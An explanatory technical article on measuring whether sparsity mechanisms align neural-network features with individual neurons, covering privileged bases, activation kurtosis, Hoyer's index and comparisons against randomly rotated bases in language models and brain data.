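# Measuring how strongly sparsity mechanisms align learned features with individual neurons

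## What it means for a feature to align with a neuron

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector. Each entry in the list is the activation of one neuron, or unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal parts, would like each neuron to respond to one kind of thing, such as planning verbs or loud noises, so that they could interpret the entries one at a time. Some neurons do this and are called monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

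One way to increase the number of readable neurons is to train the network under a sparsity mechanism, a penalty or rule that leaves most neurons inactive on any one input. The idea is that each neuron has to specialise when only a few can be active at once. Checking whether this has happened is difficult, mostly because "the features align with the neurons" can mean several things, and a measurement that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

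### Features as directions, and a two-neuron example

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the past tense in a sentence. The network usually represents it as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation vector as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and Wᵢ is its direction. It calls a representation basis-aligned if every Wᵢ has a single nonzero entry, so that each feature is represented by one neuron, and partially basis-aligned if every Wᵢ has only a few nonzero entries.

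The axes in this definition are those of the native basis, one per neuron. A rotation replaces them with another set of perpendicular axes. Multiplying every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix O (a matrix whose transpose is its inverse) performs the rotation. This changes the vectors' coordinates but preserves their lengths and the distances between them.

Two neurons are enough to show what is at stake. Take two independent features, s₁ and s₂, each active with strength 1 on 5% of inputs and otherwise 0, and store them in two neurons turned by an angle t:

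neuron 1 = cos(t) s₁ + sin(t) s₂

neuron 2 = −sin(t) s₁ + cos(t) s₂

| Active features | Share of inputs | Neurons at t = 0° | Neurons at t = 30° | Neurons at t = 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 90.25% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| s₁ only | 4.75% | (1, 0) | (0.87, −0.50) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| s₂ only | 4.75% | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| both | 0.25% | (1, 1) | (1.37, 0.37) | (1.41, 0) |

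Alignment is perfect at t = 0 and worst at 45 degrees, where neuron 1 gives the same response to either feature. Alignment improves again beyond 45 degrees, and at 90 degrees each feature is back on a single neuron, with the neurons swapped and one sign flipped. The range from 0 to 45 degrees therefore covers every case that matters.

The rotation loses no information. At any angle t, cos(t) times neuron 1 minus sin(t) times neuron 2 gives back s₁ exactly. The example therefore has polysemantic neurons without superposition, which is the storing of more features than there are neurons as overlapping directions. People often confuse the two. Neel Nanda draws the same distinction in his glossary of the field, which *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes. He says that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but that neurons can also be polysemantic because the features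 have a valid set of axes that differs from the neuron axes.

### What an L1 penalty and a top-k gate do to the axes

An L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. A top-k gate keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Both have been used in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express another network's activations through a small number of active units. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) recounts that early versions used the L1 penalty, which suppresses weaker features as a side effect, and later ones adopted the top-k rule. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) puts a top-k gate inside a language model, in the MLP layers of a small transformer, which hold most of what people call its neurons. Each layer computes V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.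 In the main model, at most 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer stay active.

The two-neuron example shows why such mechanisms might favour alignment. The average L1 cost is 0.100 at t = 0 and about 0.138 at 45 degrees, some 38% more for the same information. A penalty on the sum of squared activations would come to 0.100 at every angle, because rotation preserves length. A top-k gate with k = 1 passes an input with one active feature untouched at t = 0. At any angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees it throws away part of the signal, up to half of the squared length at 45. (Even at t = 0 it drops a feature on the 0.25% of inputs where both are active.)

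### Why the next layer can undo a rotation, and when it cannot

Without something like this, the orientation of the features is arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a two-layer network with no activation function:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are W₁x. If we rotate them to OW₁x and replace the second weight matrix by W₂O⁻¹, the output is W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same as before for every input. But each hidden neuron's activation is now a different mixture of the original ones, so we can't tell from the function alone which features belong on which neuron.

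Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer creates a problem in the two-neuron example at 45 degrees. When only s₁ is active, the neurons receive (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU changes to (0.71, 0). When both features are active, they receive (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the next layer correctly maps (0.71, 0) to s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0, then because it is linear, it must map (1.41, 0) to s₁ = 2, s₂ = 0, when the right answer is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1. No choice of next-layer weights gets both cases right. At t = 0, the ReLU changes nothing because all the activations are already nonnegative.

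*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) gives the general version. For a function σ that acts on each coordinate separately, it considers the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. A later layer can compensate for these transformations. For ReLU, they are only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings of each one. A top-k gate is stricter. It still allows reorderings, but rescaling one neuron relative to the others can change which activations are among the k largest.

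An L1 penalty, by contrast, changes the training loss but not the function the network computes. If the penalised layer is otherwise linear, training may well align the features with the axes, but one can still rotate the trained network's activations and compensate in the next layer without changing the outputs.

### A privileged basis and an aligned basis

A basis is privileged if some part of the architecture or the training treats it differently from its rotations. It is aligned if the features lie, at least roughly, on its axes. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues say that an activation function or an L1 penalty on the hidden layer can make a basis privileged, but that this does not guarantee alignment.

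There is fairly good evidence that a privileged basis can produce a kind of alignment. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes and trained small image autoencoders with them. The activations clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating the activations in a standard image classifier reduces the number of neurons that match a labelled visual concept, but not in a modified version without the ReLU at that point.

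The failures of the inference are just as instructive. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a ReLU hidden layer to squeeze ten features through five neurons, and varied only how often the features occur. When features are common, neurons tend to be monosemantic. As features get rarer, the best solutions pack several into one neuron, because rare features seldom collide. The ReLU privileges the same five axes throughout. (There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Sparse *features*, meaning rare ones, push towards polysemantic neurons, while a mechanism that makes *activations* sparse is supposed to push the other way.)

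A sparsity mechanism can also let through some of the features it is meant to discourage. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed an activation function that leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged and shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which ought to discourage features spread over many neurons. To recover the lost performance, they added a normalisation step after it that scales small vectors back up. They suspect some spread-out features get through this way.

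Sometimes the sparsity penalty does not distinguish between orientations. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart around a ring of stimuli. If all four directions shift by the same angle, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers the stimulus perfectly. If the stimuli are spread evenly around the ring, the average L1 penalty also stays the same. The penalty privileges the neuron axes, but in this case it does not favor one preferred direction over another for any neuron.

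### Five claims that are easy to run together

"Training aligned the features with the neurons" can stand for any of the following, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Measure that speaks to it |
| --- | --- |
| Activations are unusually distributed along the neuron axes | Statistics of shape such as kurtosis, in the native basis and in random rotations of it |
| The same axes recur in independently trained networks | Neuron-by-neuron matching between networks, before and after rotation |
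| The axes match meaningful features | Scores for single neurons against known features, labels or the inputs that activate them |
| The network depends on the axes | Rotation of activations inside the network, followed by a check on its performance |
| The sparsity mechanism caused the alignment | Training runs that differ only in the mechanism |

A model's activations can be distributed unusually along the coordinate axes even when its performance does not depend on those axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, in a language model with 200 million parameters. A few coordinates took extreme values, far beyond what randomly oriented features would produce. They then trained a version whose normalisation step treats all rotations alike and found the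 same heavy tails, but rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream barely changed the loss. Conversely, a layer can depend on its axes even when its features line up poorly with them. For example, rotating a ReLU layer full of polysemantic neurons usually breaks it.

Whether an axis recurs across models is also a separate question from what it means. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that one can test for recurrence without knowing what the axes mean, whereas testing for content needs an outside target. They ran both tests. Across twelve pairs of language models, the average correlation between matched units was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap with the same sign in every pair. The match with linguistic features, such as grammatical acceptability or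 the pleasantness of a word, also dropped on average under rotation, but a rotation optimised for the match did far better than the native axes. The native axes are therefore privileged but far from aligned with those features, and de Varda and colleagues note that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic.

How strongly axes recur across networks depends on the test. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers that differ only in their random starting point and found that their neurons match better in the native axes than in rotated ones. Brown and colleagues used a much stricter test, whether two networks are the same up to a reordering of neurons, and found them far from it even at large widths. I see no conflict between the results, because two networks' neurons can match better than they would after a random rotation and still be far from identical.

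 The results do not conflict.

To show that a sparsity mechanism causes alignment, a study has to rule out anything else that treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, such as the optimiser or a nonnegativity constraint. In the experiments of *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, small language models had a privileged basis in the residual stream when trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, but not when trained with plain gradient descent. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that if neurons must be nonnegative and linear in a set of independent factors, the representations with the least squared activity put at most one factor on each neuron. This is because a neuron that mixes factors needs a larger offset to stay above zero. If each factor ranges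 from −a to a, a neuron that carries one factor at full weight needs an offset of a, while one that mixes two factors with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has the same variance but needs an offset of 1.4a. In their shallow linear networks, sparsity constraints did not produce this separation, and they attribute ReLU's effect to nonnegativity rather than sparsity.

Korznikov and colleagues compared neurons in two models of the same width, one with a top-k gate and one without. They asked a language model to describe each neuron from the inputs that activate it most, and then to predict from the description alone which other inputs activate it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Neurons scored 0.866 with the gate and 0.667 without it. The gate accounts for that gap, but the ungated model, which has a ReLU and the same optimiser, was already above chance.

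## Measuring heavy tails with activation kurtosis

A neuron that carries one rare feature is near zero on most inputs and large on a few, while one that carries a little of many features takes a moderate value on nearly every input because the contributions partly cancel. If training has aligned rare features with individual neurons, the activations should therefore have heavy tails, and kurtosis is the usual measure of this. Kurtosis requires no labels or prior idea of what the features are, which makes it easy to compute but also causes most of its weaknesses.

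### One formula, two ways to apply it

The kurtosis of a set of values v with mean μ is

K = E[(v − μ)⁴] / (E[(v − μ)²])²

where E stands for the average. The numerator is the fourth central moment and the denominator is the squared variance. Because the deviations enter to the fourth power, a few large ones can outweigh thousands of small ones. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis. It pays to check which version a paper uses. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, use the name "excess kurtosis" for the ratio without the subtraction. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, use sums instead of averages and leave the mean in.

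A layer's activations can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Across-neuron kurtosis is computed from each row, which holds all the neurons' values on one input, and then averaged over many inputs. Across-input kurtosis is computed from a column, which holds one neuron's values on all inputs. Neuroscientists use both. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* calls the row measure population kurtosis and the column measure lifetime kurtosis, while *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* treats the row measure as the sparseness of the population and the column measure as the selectivity of a single neuron.

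A layer can have one of these properties without the other. For example, if one neuron out of 512 outputs 1 on every input and the rest always output 0, across-neuron kurtosis is very high, but the layer carries no information about the input. Across-input kurtosis is undefined in this case because no neuron's output varies.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, built a milder version with 100 model neurons and 10,000 stimuli. In one population each stimulus activated a new random set of neurons, while in the other the same neurons were always active. Across-neuron excess kurtosis was 1.705 in both. They also found such overlap in recordings from monkey cortex, where the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli was between 0.59 and 0.98, compared with the 0 that new random sets would give.

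### Why features in random directions give a kurtosis of 3

In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues proposed across-neuron kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis.

1. If no basis is privileged, nothing ties a feature to particular axes, so each feature should lie in a random direction.
2. A standard way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector to length 1. This works because such a Gaussian looks the same in every set of perpendicular axes.
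3. Up to its length, then, each feature's direction is a list of independent Gaussian samples.
4. The activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Multiplying a Gaussian by a constant gives a Gaussian, and so does adding independent Gaussians. The coordinates of the activation vector are therefore Gaussian samples too.
5. Their kurtosis should be 3 on average. A single vector gives a noisy estimate, so Elhage and colleagues average over many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

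The randomness in this argument comes from the directions, not the data, so the argument holds whether features are rare or common and whether one is active or a thousand. It also holds if the features are arranged relative to one another, for example to reduce interference, as long as the arrangement as a whole is randomly oriented.

A layer of 512 neurons shows how large the effect can be. If one neuron has activation 1 and the others 0, the across-neuron kurtosis is about 510. If a share p of the neurons is active at equal strength, it is

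K = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

which comes to about 62 when 8 of the 512 are active. After a random rotation, the expected value in either case is 3 × 512/514, or 2.99. A random rotation turns any vector at all into a random direction of the same length, so a rotated value near 3 confirms that the measure works and carries no news about the model.

The value of 510 is also an upper limit. Kurtosis across n neurons cannot exceed roughly n − 2, so raw values from layers of different widths are hard to compare. A layer of two neurons always has an across-neuron kurtosis of 1, because two unequal values lie equally far from their mean. The two-neuron example from the previous section would therefore give 1 at every angle of rotation.

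### Heavy tails in a 200-million-parameter language model

Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's finding that certain residual-stream coordinates in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This was odd because a feature in a random direction spreads over all d coordinates and adds only about 1/√d of its length to each, or about 1/36 in their model with 1,280 coordinates.

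They first counted outliers using Dettmers's definition, which is any value above 6 in absolute size. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that crossed this threshold at least once, roughly 2 to 5% of the total, and the number grew through the model's layers. Other thresholds gave qualitatively similar results. But the count depends on the scale of the activations and the number of tokens examined, and they turned to kurtosis to avoid an arbitrary threshold.

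Across-neuron kurtosis was far above 3 in the native basis. Applying one fixed random rotation to the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3, and it was also almost exactly 3 in the residual streams of models trained with rotations built in. I find this convincing evidence of a privileged basis, but weaker evidence about sparsity mechanisms, since the residual stream has none. The choice of optimizer can also affect kurtosis, as *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports excess kurtosis above 100 with Adam and close to 0 with gradient descent with momentum.

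In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified setting that a residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input, keeps the excess kurtosis at about the level of the input. A heavy-tailed coordinate in a late layer may therefore be inherited from an early one. Consistent with this, when they trained language models with and without residual connections using the same optimiser, the activations stayed nearly Gaussian only in the models without them. Layer 16 of one such model had an excess kurtosis of 0.259.

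### What mixing does to a single neuron

Across-input kurtosis falls under rotation for a different reason, which the two-neuron example makes easy to follow. Each of its features, active on 5% of inputs, has an excess kurtosis of

1/(0.05 × 0.95) − 6 = 15.05

To find the excess kurtosis of neuron 1, which is cos(t) s₁ + sin(t) s₂, multiply each feature's excess kurtosis by its squared variance. The product is the fourth cumulant, a quantity that adds up over independent variables and grows by c⁴ when a variable is multiplied by c. The variance of neuron 1 is the same at every angle, because cos² t + sin² t = 1. Its excess kurtosis is therefore

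15.05 (cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t)

This gives an excess kurtosis of 15.05 at perfect alignment, 11.9 at 20 degrees and 7.5 at 45 degrees. The value falls steadily, but the distribution is still heavy-tailed at 45 degrees. A neuron that mixes two rare features still stays near zero on many inputs, so an across-input excess kurtosis above 0 does not by itself indicate alignment.

The Gaussian shape appears only when a neuron mixes many features. With n independent features of this kind on n neurons, the average excess kurtosis over random directions is 15.05 × 3/(n + 2). This is 11.3 for two features (just below the value at 20 degrees), 3.8 for ten, and about 0.09 for 512. Ji and colleagues prove that mixing d independent coordinates with a dense orthogonal matrix shrinks their excess kurtosis to the order of 1/d, which is the same scaling. Their result assumes that no single coordinate dominates the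 mixture, and they describe the independence assumption as an approximation. Real features tend to occur together, so their mixtures can be less Gaussian than the formula implies.

### Where kurtosis misleads

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the basis is arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if the strengths of the features are themselves Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3 in every basis, even when the features align perfectly with neurons. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, but moderately common features cause the same problem. If features are simply on or off and each is on for about 21% of inputs, their excess kurtosis is 0 and stays 0 however much they are mixed. If each is on for half of inputs, their excess kurtosis is −2, so alignment gives a lower value than mixing does.

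A high value can also mislead, because a few coordinates can produce it. If 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last is always 20, across-neuron kurtosis is about 74, higher than in the layer of 512 with 8 cleanly separated active neurons. Without the last coordinate, it would be 3. A layer's average kurtosis therefore cannot distinguish widespread alignment from alignment confined to one unusual axis.

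*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) addresses this by pairing excess kurtosis with what it calls the fixed-dimension ratio. Each coordinate has a mean absolute activation over tokens, and the ratio is the largest of these means divided by their median. It is about 25 in the example above, and 1 in a layer where every neuron fires equally often and equally strongly, however sparse the layer is. Kurtosis across inputs also helps, because a coordinate that is large on every input need not have heavy tails across inputs.

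Sampling error can also be severe. Suppose a neuron fires on 5% of inputs and has a true excess kurtosis of 15.05. In a sample of 100 inputs, it will fire about five times, give or take two. Three firings give an estimate of 28.4, and seven give 9.4. With 10,000 inputs, the corresponding range is 14.2 to 16.0. Features that occur once in 100,000 tokens would need samples several orders of magnitude larger.

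Measuring too few neurons causes similar errors in across-neuron kurtosis. Lehky and colleagues obtained an average excess kurtosis of 2.2 from 66 neurons in the primary visual cortex, with striped patterns as stimuli, and −0.7 from 10 neurons. The larger group was recorded simultaneously and the smaller one in separate sessions, but the difference in kurtosis almost disappeared when they reduced the larger group to 10 neurons, because ten values are too few to show a tail.

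The most basic limit of kurtosis is that it doesn't measure meaning. A neuron that fires on the 5% of inputs that contain a past-tense verb has an excess kurtosis of 15.05. A neuron that fires on two unrelated things, each present in 2.5% of inputs and never together, has the same activation distribution and therefore the same kurtosis, although the first neuron is monosemantic and the second polysemantic. Ranking neurons by kurtosis can even put a polysemantic neuron above a monosemantic one. A monosemantic neuron for a feature present in 10% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, less than the 7.5 of the neuron that mixes two rarer features equally.

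Research on the residual stream has the same gap. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work described the stream's privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without identifying what those axes do.

### Hoyer's index

Some of these problems are specific to the fourth power, and a gentler measure avoids them. Hoyer's sparsity index, from *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), compares the sum of the absolute values with the length of the vector:

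H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

It is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same absolute value. The table shows both measures, computed across neurons, for the cases above, with active neurons at equal strength and the others at 0.

| Activation vector | Kurtosis | Hoyer's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 512 neurons active | 510 | 1.00 |
| 8 of 512 active | 62 | 0.92 |
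| 108 of 512 active | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 256 of 512 active | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Any of these after a random rotation | about 3.0 | about 0.21 |
| 1,279 Gaussian coordinates and one at 20 | 74 | 0.30 |

With 108 neurons active, kurtosis is the same before and after rotation, while Hoyer's index falls from 0.57 to 0.21. The single outlier in the last row multiplies the kurtosis by 25 but raises Hoyer's index only from 0.21 to 0.30. Hoyer's index also has a weakness: it measures size from zero instead of from the mean, so adding the same constant to every activation changes it.

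Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties that such a measure should have. One is that moving some of a large entry's size to a smaller entry should make the vector less sparse. Their version of kurtosis fails this test because it rises slightly when (0.3, 1, 2) becomes (0.31, 0.99, 2). Hoyer's index has five of the six properties, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, has all six. They also found that kurtosis barely changes as a vector becomes sparser, then rises sharply when the vector is already close to maximally sparse. The table shows the same pattern, with most of the range in kurtosis lying between 8 active neurons and 1.

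The choice of measure can change where a study finds an effect. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex, with and without a step that subtracts the activity of neighbouring units. Over ten pairs of training runs, the subtraction consistently lowered kurtosis across neurons but had no reliable effect on the Gini or Hoyer values. For single channels across inputs, it consistently lowered the Gini and Hoyer values but not kurtosis.

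### A score for one neuron on one input

Kurtosis summarises a whole set of activations. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, wanted a number for one neuron on one input that they could compute during training, without a labelled set of features. Their score is

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z is the neuron's current activation and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its past activations. They reason that a monosemantic neuron deviates strongly from its mean, and does so rarely because its feature is rare. (Their aim was to find such neurons in order to suppress them, on the hypothesis that large models perform better with fewer.)

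If the mean and variance come from the same inputs, the deviation score φ averages 1, and the average of φ² is exactly the kurtosis across inputs. For a neuron that carries one of the features in the two-neuron example, φ is 19 when the feature is present and about 0.05 when it is absent. At 45 degrees, an input with one active feature scores only 8.5. The deviation score can therefore identify the inputs responsible for a heavy tail, but it is no better than kurtosis at distinguishing one feature from two.

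### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Kurtosis is more informative about meaning when the values have meaningful labels. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) computes kurtosis from a neuron's weights instead of its activations. Multiplying the weight vector w by the model's output matrix U gives one number per vocabulary token. For the neuron's output weights, this number indicates how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. High kurtosis over these numbers means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the others.

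As a check, they compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had identified as encoding single concepts. The median concept neuron ranked at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because the concept neurons were already known for having coherent vocabulary projections. But removing them also makes the model worse at generating text about the concept, which is independent evidence that they matter.

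Their method, ROTATE, then searches for directions near w with higher vocabulary kurtosis. It minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where v is a rotated copy of w and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The cosine term keeps v close to the original neuron. After each search the method masks the tokens that contributed most and starts again, so that one neuron yields up to 50 directions. Outliers are a nuisance here too: badly trained tokens with extreme embeddings attract the search unless the method masks them from the start.

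To test the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then write some texts that fit the description and some that did not. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Across two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, 46 to 71% passed, compared with 33 to 49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25% for a random baseline. Many individual neurons seem to contain several directions that are easier to interpret than the neuron as a whole, as one would expect if features and neurons are poorly aligned. High kurtosis alone was not enough to find these directions, since a standard algorithm that also seeks high kurtosis did no better than chance on the Gemma model.

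## Comparing the neuron basis with randomly rotated bases

A kurtosis of 15 or a Hoyer index of 0.3 is hard to interpret on its own, because both depend on how rare the features are and how wide the layer is. Rotating the recorded activations keeps feature rarity and layer width fixed, so any change in the measure must come from the axes. This calculation uses only stored data and is a different experiment from rotating activations inside a running network or retraining the network afterwards.

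### Drawing a random rotation

The comparison requires rotations drawn uniformly, so that no orientation is more likely than another. The standard procedure for drawing such a rotation for a layer of n neurons has three steps.

1. Fill an n × n matrix G with independent samples from a standard Gaussian.
2. Compute the QR decomposition G = QR, where Q is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
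3. Multiply each column of Q by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of R.

People often forget the third step, which is to make the diagonal of R positive. Flipping the sign of a column of Q and of the matching row of R leaves their product unchanged, so G has many valid decompositions, and the rules numerical libraries use to pick one can favour some orientations. Requiring a positive diagonal leaves exactly one decomposition, and Q is then uniformly distributed. For any fixed rotation O, OG has the same distribution as G, because a Gaussian looks the same in every set of perpendicular axes. The decomposition of OG is (OQ)R, with the same R, so OQ has the same distribution as Q.

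Half of the matrices drawn this way also contain a reflection. Flipping the sign of one column removes it and doesn't change kurtosis or absolute correlations.

If X is the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, the rotated activations are XQ, where Q is the same random rotation matrix for every input. In a layer of 512 neurons, each new axis mixes all 512 with weights of typical size around 1/√512, or 0.044.

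The comparison depends on whether one rescales the neurons first. If one neuron varies a thousand times more than the rest, every rotated axis is mostly a scaled-down copy of that neuron, and this alone will make the neuron basis look special. Giving every neuron the same variance before rotating prevents this, but the rotation then preserves distances between the rescaled activations instead of the original ones.

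### The privilege gap and the ceiling

The privilege gap is the value of a measure M in the native basis minus its average over N random rotations:

gap = M(X) − (1/N) Σ M(XQᵣ)

The comparison should include the spread of the N rotated values, which shows how unusual the native basis is among all possible bases. Even if none of the rotated values reaches the native value, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/(N + 1), which is 0.09 for 10 rotations and 0.01 for 99.

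In the two-neuron example, perfect alignment gives an across-input excess kurtosis of 15.05, while random rotations average 11.29 with a standard deviation of 2.66. The gap of 3.76 is only 1.4 standard deviations, even though no basis could be better aligned. In wide layers, the measure averages over hundreds of axes, so the standard deviation is usually far smaller. A trivial gap can then look impressive because it is many standard deviations wide.

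It helps to compare the native value with a ceiling, the value of the measure under the best rotation anyone can find. In the two-neuron example, the ceiling is 15.05 whatever the starting angle, because some rotation always puts each feature back on its own axis. With the features turned by 20 degrees, the native value is 11.94, which is 17% of the way from the random average to the ceiling. At 45 degrees, the native value is 7.5, and the gap between it and the random average is −3.8. A gap near zero can therefore mean that the features are about as aligned with the axes as they would be under a random rotation, and a negative gap can mean that they lie far from the axes.

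(A positive gap does not always reflect learning. In a layer with a top-k gate, rotation lowers sparsity even before training, because it mixes the zeros with the nonzero activations.)

In a wide layer, finding the ceiling over all rotations requires a search. de Varda and colleagues write the rotation as Q = exp(S), the matrix exponential of S, where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so they can use ordinary gradient descent on S. They start from S = 0, which gives the native basis. This search can settle on a local optimum, so the true ceiling may be higher than the value it finds.

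Researchers also test bases between the native one and a random one. Any rotation consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Q^α turns each plane by α times its angle, so α = 0 gives the native basis and α = 1 gives the full rotation. In a wide layer, the angles of a random rotation are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, and the average cosine between a neuron's old and new axes is sin(πα)/(πα). This is 0.98 at α = 0.1, a tilt of about 10 degrees, and 0.64 at α = 0.5, a tilt of about 50 degrees. If the native axes are special, the measure should fall smoothly as α grows.

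### Matching on one set of inputs and scoring on another

The measure M can be how well single axes match some target, such as the neurons of another network or a property of the input, instead of a statistic of shape. De Varda and colleagues use such a matching score. For each target, they find the axis whose activations correlate with it most strongly in absolute value on one set of inputs. They then compute the correlation on new inputs, keeping the sign from the first set, and average over targets.

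The new inputs are essential because picking the best of many axes inflates the score. If a layer has 768 neurons, none of them related to the target, and the matching uses 376 sentences, the best absolute correlation will still be about 0.17 by chance. The selected neuron's correlation on new sentences will average zero. The native and rotated bases have the same number of axes to pick from, so some of this inflation cancels in the gap between them, but none of it cancels in the ceiling. With more neurons than sentences, some direction will generally correlate perfectly with any target, even random noise, and a search over rotations will look for that direction, so a ceiling scored on its own training inputs is worthless.

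De Varda and colleagues used 60% of the inputs for matching and for fitting the best rotation, 20% for deciding when to stop the search, and 20% for the final score. They kept paired sentences in the same part. For the brain data, they held out whole passages because neighbouring sentences share content and brain responses change slowly.

Matching on signed rather than absolute correlation made the gap between the native and rotated bases marginal in one of the two brain experiments. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, all neurons have components of the same sign along one shared direction. A rotation produces axes with components of both signs, so under signed matching it has partners for targets of either sign, while the native basis does not.

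### Twelve language models without a sparsity penalty

De Varda and colleagues applied this method to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They used ten random rotations per condition and 11 values of α. None of the models was trained with a sparsity penalty on the residual stream, so the results show how much alignment to expect without one.

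They first matched Pythia-160M against each of the other models and against a second copy of itself trained from a different random seed, using 627 sentences. Across these 12 pairs, mentioned earlier, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap was positive in every pair and averaged 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two copies of Pythia matched each other best, at 0.30, but their gap was about the same size as the others. Sharing an architecture therefore seems to make networks more similar overall without increasing how closely their axes align.

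De Varda and colleagues also tested whether alignment declines with α in each pair, and the combined p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁰. But neighbouring values of α give nearly the same axes, so the 11 points on each curve are far from independent, and a smooth curve will often fall steadily by chance. The comparison across pairs is more reliable. Its p-value of 0.0005 is the smallest possible in a two-sided test with 12 pairs, although all 12 include Pythia-160M.

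The brain comparison used fMRI recordings from nine people who read the same sentences in two experiments. Each target was one voxel, a small block of tissue, in the brain's language network. A full rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. These correlations are tiny, partly because the recordings are noisy. The analysis used only the most reliable fifth of voxels, and even these correlated with themselves across sessions at only 0.09 and 0.13.

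For the linguistic features, the targets were labels and ratings.

| Feature set | Gap | Models with a positive gap | Score under the best rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical acceptability, 12 phenomena | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings of words, six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
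| Emotional ratings of words, three scales | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The average gap was positive for all 12 grammatical phenomena and statistically significant for eight. It tended to be larger for phenomena that depend on word forms, such as irregular participles and agreement, than for purely structural rules. The average gap was also positive in all 32 combinations of four network depths and eight targets (other models, two brain experiments and five feature sets), and significant in 28.

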